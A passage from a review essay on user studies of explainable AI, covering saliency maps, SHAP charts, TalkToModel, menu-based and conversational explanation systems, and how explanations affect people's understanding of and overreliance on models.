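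The researchers had planted six common problems. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average, and the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. One said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, though they probably didn't need a chart to work that out. Only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing.

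On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Experienced users may not recognise a fault even when it is plainly visible in a chart. Nobody looked for the problems without charts, so the study doesn't show that the charts made people less careful.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but found the explanations about as reasonable. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. People who saw the simpler model's charts read them more accurately and with less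 effort than people who saw SHAP charts.

### Can people learn from an explanation?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, judged saliency maps by how much they helped people predict a network's outputs:

usefulness = (share of outputs people predict correctly after learning with maps) / (share they predict correctly after learning without maps)

A value above 1 means the maps helped. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of about 240 on each of three tasks. Participants studied five photographs with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs, and repeated this three times. They saw maps only while learning, so the maps could not reveal the answers during the tests.

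In the first task, a network used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, it sorted the leaves of two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of two fox species, and the network had misclassified half of the photographs. The table gives the percentage of outputs that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests. An asterisk marks a significant advantage over having no map.

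| What participants saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and outputs only | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Also a map unrelated to the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Also a plain gradient map | 66 | 85* | 60 |
| Also a SmoothGrad map | 74* | 85* | 56 |
| Also a Grad-CAM map | 82* | 83 | 54 |

The results for huskies and wolves are the clearest success for saliency maps among these experiments. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted four in five of the network's outputs. Knowing about dogs did not help them, because the network was wrong on half of the examples. People shown unrelated maps did no better than people shown none, so the benefit did not come just from looking at the photographs more carefully. No method was best throughout, and plain gradient maps did little for huskies but were among the most useful for leaves.

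None of the six methods tested helped with the fox task. To find out why, Colin and colleagues compared the maps' faithfulness and complexity with their usefulness, but neither property explained the failure. They measured faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels, and some of the most faithful maps by this measure were among the least useful on the other two tasks.

The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. A map can show that the network used a fox's ears, but if both species have similar ears, the user also needs to know what about them mattered, such as whether they were pointed or broad. The researchers described this as the user knowing "where" but not "what". Their explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results, and the three tasks differed in many other ways.

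Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied whether people learn about the subject itself. Their participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. A simulated assistant offered explanations, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each participant answered three questions about every fact, one before help, one with help and one afterwards without it.

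The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

c = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

If someone's score rises from 50% to 67%, c is 0.34. For falling scores, they divided by the first score instead. They ran three experiments, each presenting the assistant's help differently.

| What the assistant showed | Participants | Improvement with help | Learning afterwards | Learning from "correct" or "not quite" alone |
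|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and an explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after people had given their own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People gave better answers with the assistant's help in all three experiments, but they learned significantly more than they did from minimal feedback only when the assistant gave no recommendation. In that case, they had to work out for themselves which meal the fact about avocados favoured before they could use it. A replication with new participants confirmed the result.

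The result of the second experiment is slightly unexpected under the process view. People who have just chosen one meal and see the assistant recommend the other have a reason to wonder why, and such surprises are supposed to make them want an explanation. Participants corrected many of their answers but learned no more than the comparison group. The averages include people whose first answers were right and who had no reason to be surprised, so this is only a rough test of the idea.

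These experiments have other limits. The assistant was always right, so they can't show whether people would follow a misleading explanation less often if it came without a recommendation. On-screen arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have affected what people read. People who enjoy thinking hard learned more from the explanations than people who don't. A fact about avocados explains the food, not the program that assessed it, so it is not a feature attribution.

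### Why people think they have understood

Kaur's participants were confident about charts they often misread, which resembles the illusion of explanatory depth that Rozenblit and Keil reported in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People learned a seven-point scale of understanding from examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

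People may overestimate how well they understand a thing because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that somebody who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker probably wants instructions for connecting a phone, not an account of radio waves. Someone who can operate the speaker may then feel able to explain it. People may also count what they could easily look up as something they already know, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this possibility to answers from AI.

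*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners are particularly likely to overestimate their understanding right after receiving an explanation. A user who feels that a heat map has made things clear has little reason to look further, even if she has misread it.

The experiments on AI show a similar gap between how well people think they understand and how well they perform. Participants in HIVE rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.7 before the task, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The rating was 3.8 after it and fell to 3.5 only when they saw their scores. Judging a series of heat maps apparently did not lower people's ratings the way trying to explain something did in Rozenblit and Keil's experiment.

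In Bansal's experiment, too, higher satisfaction did not mean better decisions. On the beer reviews, 57% of participants found the AI's help useful when it showed only its confidence. This rose to 70% when it also gave adaptive explanations written by one of the researchers, but those explanations did not significantly improve decisions. In HIVE, people said they would give up a model with explanations for one without them only if the second was on average 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky the task was. They said this even though the maps did not help them find the right bird when the network was wrong.

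Telling users how well they have done can correct a false sense of understanding. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave participants such feedback, including Bansal's. But a user at work may not find out for months, if ever, whether a decision was right.

### Why the explanations failed

An explanation can fail because it misdescribes the model, because it answers a question the user did not have, or because the user does not think about it. Only the second of these failures directly supports Mueller and colleagues' claim that explaining depends on the user's goals and situation. A map that misdescribes the model would mislead anyone who believed it, and users may ignore even an explanation that suits them.

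Unfaithful explanations are a danger, since the sanity checks showed that some popular maps barely depend on the network. Users are also poor at noticing the problem, judging by the people who found Kaur's rearranged charts reasonable. But faithfulness did not account for what happened with the foxes, and Bansal's results don't settle how much faithfulness matters either. Accuracy did not improve when the researchers replaced LIME's highlighted words with phrases that a person had chosen, but those phrases were better arguments that had nothing to do with how the model had reached its answer, so the change did not make the explanations more faithful.

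The fox example is the best evidence that the maps didn't answer users' questions. Participants wanted to know how the network distinguished two similar animals, but the maps showed them which parts of the image it had used. Similarly, people in HIVE needed to know which prediction was correct, and the maps mostly helped them see which one the network had chosen. One of Kaur's participants made a similar complaint: "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization." In Bansal's study, the highlighted words gave reasons for the AI's answer to people who needed to know when to reject it. They did not ignore the words, since the explanations changed how often they agreed with the AI.

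Still, these failures support only part of the claim. They show that an explanation has to fit its user's purpose, but not that the user has to be able to reply. The experimenters set the same question in advance for every participant, and a better fixed explanation might have answered it, perhaps by stating which ear shape the network associates with each fox.

People most likely failed to learn from food recommendations with explanations because they paid little attention to the explanations. They could get the right answer without thinking about the explanation, and people did learn from the same kind of explanation when the recommendation was removed and they needed the explanation to decide. Removing the recommendation only changes a fixed display, so it did not require a conversation. Inattention could also explain why highlighting had no effect in the 2025 tutoring experiment, but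 people may just as well have read the highlights and found them irrelevant.

Researchers could separate these causes more often than they do. Swapping a faithful map for an unfaithful one would show whether faithfulness affects the result. If people behave the same way with a meaningless map, they are probably ignoring the real one. Asking people beforehand what they want to know would reveal a mismatch. Misread charts are harder to classify, because the chart may be accurate, relevant and carefully studied. People read the simpler model's charts more accurately, which suggests that better design can prevent some of these mistakes. Others may become apparent only when a user says what she thinks the chart means.

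### What the successful tasks had in common

Colin's participants could not ask questions, yet many of them learned how a network made its decisions, so one-shot outputs can sometimes explain. The kind of task also matters. The location of the colour almost revealed the rule in the husky task, while the maps in the leaf task could direct attention to veins or edges that a beginner would not have thought to compare. Both tasks had only two classes, and people saw 15 examples with maps, so they could form a guess and check it against the next photograph.

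Unlike the useful maps, each successful explanation about food contained a fact that people could apply to another meal. But as with the maps, all the participants had the same question, which the researchers knew in advance, and they had no recommended answer to copy, so they had to use the explanation to work something out. The developer who spots "Posting" on LIME's list is in a similar position.

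Many uses of explanations lack these advantages. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) blame the field's contradictory results partly on poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users. They recommend that studies report what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis. A developer checking a classifier for an obvious shortcut has much in common with the people who learned to predict the husky network. But the rejected loan applicant sees one chart about one decision, has no other examples to compare it with, and has a question that the bank did not choose.

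## Systems that let users ask back, 2012 to 2026

The rejected applicant needs a way to ask her own question. Researchers have built systems that allow this, but they differ in how much they do with a question. The simplest offer a menu of prepared questions, each with an answer that is the same for everybody. Others accept typed questions but may only work out which calculation the user wants and put the result into a sentence, much as MYCIN did with its rules. For mutual adjustment, the program has to detect from a reply what the user has misunderstood and explain differently, while the user revises her mental model. Evidence that a menu helps people would support letting them choose what to read, but not the stronger claim that explaining takes two parties who adapt to each other.

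Few studies have properly tested systems that let users ask back. In *Beyond one-shot explanations*, Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) started from 1,339 publications on dialogue-based explanation and found only 14 that met their criteria. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* reviews 48 user studies of all kinds of interactive explanation and calls the evidence for its benefits unclear.

### Users who change the system

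In 2012, Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied people personalising a music recommender and taught some of them how it chose songs. Those whose mental models improved most were also more likely to get the recommender to work to their satisfaction. This fits the idea that understanding a system helps people give it better feedback, although those who learned most may also have been the most motivated.

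Kulesza's team developed the idea into "explanatory debugging" in 2015. The system explains its predictions to the user, who explains corrections back to the system. For example, the system lists the words that led it to file a message under a topic, and the user changes how much those words count. People who used this method understood the system better and corrected it more efficiently than those using an ordinary learning program.

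The user and the system both adjust here, but the system changes its predictions, not how it explains them. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) point out in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* that such research mainly aims to improve the model rather than a layperson's understanding. The approach also suits a person's own music or mail better than a loan decision, because no bank would let an applicant reduce the weight given to her missed payment.

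In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared interactive and static explanations of an algorithm for university admissions. The interactive version let people change an applicant's details and see what the algorithm decided. People who used it understood the algorithm better than people with a static display but took longer, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, raise another objection, that Cheng's team did not measure what people could guess before they saw an explanation. If people were randomly assigned to the displays, both groups should have guessed about equally well beforehand. The objection therefore applies more to how much people learned than to which display taught them more.

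### What practitioners wanted

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Eleven knew the technical details of LIME, and nobody knew the technical details of any other method.

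All 26 interviewees liked getting some understanding of a deep network, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for or against a prediction. But 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation, and 23 disliked being unable to ask their own questions. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague they could ask about a diagnosis. All but two interviewees brought up dialogue before the interviewers did.

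Almost as many, 24, complained that they could not tell how accurate an explanation was. One asked, "How do you expect me to use it meaningfully?" An accuracy estimate printed next to the chart would address that complaint without any dialogue. Another common wish was to get explanations without learning commands, and a well-designed menu would be enough for that. The 23 who wanted the system to remember context and take follow-up questions were asking for something closer to a conversation.

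The interviews show what these people wanted, but not whether it would help them. Lakkaraju's team chose people who already worked with explanations and had run into their limits, so the participants were unusually keen to have better ones. In the interviews by Hoffman and Mueller's group, only about half of the professionals said they needed better explanations.

### How TalkToModel answers a question

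Several of the same researchers built TalkToModel, a program that answers typed questions about any classifier that works on tables of data. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates it on a model that predicts diabetes. A user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher.

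A language model first translates the question into a short program. In simplified form, it reads:

keep patients with age > 30 → predict → raise BMI by 10 → predict

To train the translator on a new dataset, TalkToModel inserts the dataset's feature names and values into prepared sentences, producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and programs. While translating, it blocks any output that would break the rules of its query language, so the resulting program can always run.

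TalkToModel then runs the program on the data and the classifier. The share of these patients whom the classifier labels diabetic rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. TalkToModel inserts these numbers into a prewritten sentence, which also states which patients it selected and what it changed. Slack and colleagues preferred templates to free text because a template can't add invented information.

The user next asks how important BMI is for "the over thirty group" and learns that it ranks 2.86 on average among eight features. The user then asks which two features matter more "for these people". TalkToModel retrieves the last group it selected in the conversation, applies the same filter and names glucose and a measure of family history.

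A question about importance requires an attribution, and different methods may give different ones. TalkToModel calculates five, four with LIME at different settings and one with a version of SHAP, and tests which is the most faithful. It adds small random changes to the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves:

F(m) = (1/N) Σₙ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m) |

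Here f(x) is the original prediction, εₙ is one of N = 10,000 sets of random changes, and m selects the features that receive them. The score for an attribution adds up the results for its top feature, its top two, and so on up to half of all features:

faithfulness = F(top 1) + F(top 2) + … + F(top K)

TalkToModel presents the attribution with the highest score and settles near-ties by how stable the rankings are. This is a sensible safeguard that Lakkaraju's interviewees had reason to want, but the best of five attributions may still not be good. Because the random changes are small, the method also favours attributions that describe the model's behaviour for inputs close to the patient's. The loan applicant wanted to know about a large change, from a low income to a high one, so she would do better to ask TalkToModel for a counterfactual.

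The translation step can fail unnoticed because a wrong program still runs, so the user may get a correct answer to a different question. She has a chance to spot this by reading the restated group and change. On test questions that other people had reworded, the best translator produced exactly the right program 64% of the time for data on loans, 66% for data on reoffending and 77% for data on diabetes. When a question required a combination of operations that the translator had not seen in training, it was right between 24% and 51% of the time.

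### Faster answers than a dashboard

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 health workers and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person used TalkToModel to answer five questions about the diabetes model and a popular dashboard to answer five similar ones. In the dashboard, they had to find the right tab and settings.

| | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 86% | 75% |
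| Health workers: answers that were correct | 92% | 66% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 94% | 74% |
| Professionals: answers that were correct | 100% | 63% |
| Median time per question | 76 seconds | 159 seconds |

Counting unanswered questions as failures, health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. TalkToModel failed to handle only 6 of more than 1,000 inputs. Of the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional objected, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself."

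In the TalkToModel study, people looked up facts that the researchers had chosen, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Nearly half of the mistakes with the comparison dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction, which took several steps to find. The study shows that typing a question can be much easier than searching through tabs. It did not test whether people could later predict what the model would do. The dashboard was also interactive, so the study did not compare TalkToModel with a printed explanation.

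TalkToModel adapts to the user's questions but not to her beliefs. It tracks which patients she was discussing. Moore and Swartout's 1989 program also recorded its assumptions about what the user knew, but TalkToModel would have no such assumptions to check if she typed "Huh?" The few requests it failed to handle included some to elaborate on an answer.

### The same explanations on a menu and in a report

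Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues came closest to separating the benefit of asking questions from the benefit of getting more information. Their participants learned about a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group could click on questions and read the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a written report.

The questions covered the most and least important attributes, the strength of each attribute, what changes would reverse the prediction, which conditions would keep it the same, what would happen if one attribute changed, and how common that attribute's values were. The program did not interpret typed language, so it could not misinterpret a question, but it also did not adapt its answers.

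Participants first predicted the model's output for several people without help. In the learning phase, they made a prediction, saw the model's output and its explanations, then predicted the output for a slightly altered person. Finally, they predicted the outputs for the original cases again without help. This procedure measures what Mindlin and colleagues call functional understanding, which lets someone anticipate what a system will do without necessarily knowing how it works inside.

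The groups did about equally well at the start, but the menu group did better at the end (p = 0.004). By the paper's test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the menu group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But people in the menu group did not feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident. The researchers would have missed the effect if they had only asked people to rate their understanding.

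The report contained every answer in the menu, so the menu can't have helped by giving people more information. It may have helped because choosing a question made people think about what they didn't know, or because the full report was too much to read at once. Splitting the report into pages would help separate these explanations.

A serious concern about this result is that Mindlin's team analysed only 107 of the 200 people it recruited. The excluded participants included people who justified their final answers by "work-life balance", a meaningless attribute that the researchers had added to catch inattention. The check is reasonable, but some people might have mentioned the attribute because the explanations had confused them. If one format confused more people than the other, excluding them could distort the comparison.

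The team also compared the 15 menu users who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions. They typically began with the most important attributes and then explored what would happen if one of them changed, though both groups rated this second kind of explanation the least useful. This doesn't prove that the questions caused the improvement, because more attentive people may both ask more questions and learn more. But it is another reason not to design explanations based on users' ratings.

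### Follow-up questions about saliency maps

Zhang, Yang and Li let people ask any question about a heat map. They recruited 120 people from many academic fields and showed them explanations made with Grad-CAM or LIME. Half then discussed an example by text with a human expert, whom they believed to be a computer program. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the same material alone.

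Before and after, participants saw five photographs that three neural networks had classified identically. Only the explanations differed, and participants had to pick the network that would be most accurate on new images. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
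| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

People who could ask an expert questions improved, while those who only read hardly did. The first group asked 397 questions, many about basics such as what a deep learning model is, what the colours meant and how the method produced the map. A designer could answer many of these in advance on a help page. The expert also gave them information that wasn't in the reading material, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of asking from the benefit of extra information.

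The researchers chose photographs for which the more accurate network had the more sensible map, such as a map that covered a cat's head and body instead of the background. They said they wanted to test whether people could use a map when it held useful information, not whether maps usually do. A participant who learned from the conversation that a sensible map can be misleading, as the sanity checks showed, might therefore have scored lower.

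The human expert gives an idea of what good conversation might achieve. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the expert with a model called EMCEE. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images and text, and used it to generate practice conversations about explanations. A second program removed answers it classified as false. They trained the model on the rest and repeated the cycle five times.

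Sixty people took part, five for each combination of three groups (EMCEE, the original LLaVA-1.5 and reading alone) and four explanation methods. Averaged over the methods, the share of correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with the original model and from 45% to 47% with reading alone. The improvement differed significantly between groups (interaction of group and time, p = 0.007), but five people per combination are too few to compare the explanation methods reliably.

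### Chat, dashboard and overreliance

These trials measured understanding, but a loan officer also has to decide when to ignore the model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. For each application, they made a decision, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision.

The first group saw only the advice. The second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The third got the same explanations through a chat with buttons. The fourth used the same chat, but it also drew attention to the three features each person had named as reasons for their first decision, an idea taken from Miller's evaluative AI. The fifth typed questions to GPT-4, which could retrieve and rephrase the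 explanations. He and colleagues added this last group as a follow-up to their registered plan.

They measured two ways of relying on advice well: how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat with own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
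| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

No group made correct decisions as often as the AI (70%), and the differences between groups were not significant. Every form of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer, and the GPT-4 chat did this significantly more than the dashboard. People who used the chat kept a correct answer about one time in nine. They also took almost three times as long as people who saw only the advice.

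The paper's abstract reports that the conversational interface improved understanding compared with the dashboard. In the results, however, neither button chat differed significantly from the dashboard on understanding, and the GPT-4 group did worse than every other group that had explanations on the one objective measure. That measure compares the features that people said had influenced their own decision with those that SHAP ranked highest for the model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly.

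He et al. suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth and that fluent conversation strengthened it. People who felt they understood and trusted the system did tend to rely on it too much, but the researchers did not test the illusion directly.

Choosing what to ask may matter more for understanding than the conversational form, which would reconcile the trials' seemingly conflicting results. Mindlin's menu did better than a report that presented every explanation at once. The dashboard tested by He already let people choose what to look at, and putting the same choices into a chat added no clear benefit. People using TalkToModel did do better than people using a dashboard, but at finding specific facts quickly. This is only a hypothesis because the tasks differed so much, but a trial could test it by giving people the same explanations in a report, a menu and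 a chat.

### Do language models adapt to the user?

A system can hold a typed conversation without adjusting its explanations to the user. In a scenario by Mathur and Desai, a student called Kimi makes the same kind of algebra mistake three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. She is misreading which term to isolate. A human tutor might have discovered this by asking her what she thought had gone wrong. Mathur and Desai argue that much research on conversational explanation still treats conversation as a way of delivering content. They want researchers to study the whole sequence of turns, including repairs, timing and tone. They present the argument as a provocation and have no user data to support it.

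Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions could make a language model adapt to the user in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. Their model explained the board game Quarto, the sleep cycle or black holes, not the output of another AI system, so the study is only indirect evidence about heat maps. But it tests monitoring and scaffolding, which the other trials mostly leave out.

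For one group, Llama 3.1 received a brief instruction to act as an explainer. For the other, it also received definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and was told to use them. After exclusions, 277 people remained. With the detailed instructions, the model checked people's knowledge more often, and people sent more messages and did more of the explaining themselves. They also rated its behaviour as more co-constructive, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

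People did not learn more with the detailed instructions. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly with the instructions and 75.1% without them. On questions that required them to apply what they had learned, they scored 69.5% with the instructions and 67.0% without them, which is not a significant difference.

The model's response to confusion may be part of the reason. In 14 conversations with the detailed instructions, someone signalled that they had not understood. On average, the model's next explanations used simpler sentences when the topic was sleep or black holes, but their complexity rose by 38% when it was Quarto. Readability is a crude measure of adaptation, because a good reply to a confused player might be a longer worked example. Fichtel and colleagues also read nine conversations closely and found that the model's adjustments were superficial.

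In the group with detailed instructions, people who explained more themselves tended to score higher, as research on self-explanation would predict. But the correlation was weak, and people who already understood the subject would have found it easier to explain. Because both groups had a conversation, the study can't show whether conversation works better than a good text. It does show that a language model can seem more collaborative without teaching people more.

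Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may be much better at working out what a user has misunderstood. They may also improve on GPT-4's poor results in He's experiment. But better models will write more convincing replies too, so we can't assume that overreliance will fall as they improve.

### Who supplies the facts

A fluent answer can hide an unfaithful account of the model, and the risk depends partly on how the system produces the answer. TalkToModel takes every number from a calculation and every sentence from a template. In He's experiment, GPT-4 could use the same calculations as the dashboard but described the results in its own words. EMCEE writes its answers from a description of the classifier and the explanation, and its method does not check a reply against what the network would do.

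Zhang and colleagues had three people check 30 of EMCEE's answers from the trial. The checkers judged about five in six factually correct, compared with a little under three in four for the original model. Among people who talked to EMCEE, trust in the explanation methods rose by 0.65 to 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that trust may be deserved, but the users were beginners with no easy way to tell which answers were wrong. The practice conversations that the filter rejected included one in which the model said that Grad-CAM has no limitations.

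The filter also checks less than its results may suggest. The researchers trained it on true and false statements about machine learning and explanation methods, and it classified about 80% of new ones correctly. A reply can pass the filter because it describes Grad-CAM correctly in general, yet still give the wrong reason why this network classified this animal as a cat.

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot meant to tie its replies to records of how a system produced its result, such as its data sources and processing steps. The prototype adds these records to the language model's instructions. In one example, the system has learned to describe the class "Oscar-winning actor" from positive and negative cases. When asked about an actor who won an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot appropriately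 replies that its records do not cover this.

Earlier in the same exchange, though, the chatbot says that an actor who was only nominated would not belong to the class. Anybody could infer that from the name of the class, so the reply doesn't show that the chatbot has described the rule the system learned. Kalo's team tested the prototype with simulated users and had a language model mark the conversations, which received average marks between 4.2 and 5 out of 5 for correctness and fidelity. These marks are weak evidence of whether a person would have understood the system or noticed a plausible mistake.

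Tone may matter as well. Mathur and Desai ask whether people would be less willing to challenge the same explanation if it came from a warm, cooperative agent instead of an authoritative one. None of the trials described here compared faithful replies with equally fluent unfaithful ones, so they don't show how well users can tell the two apart.
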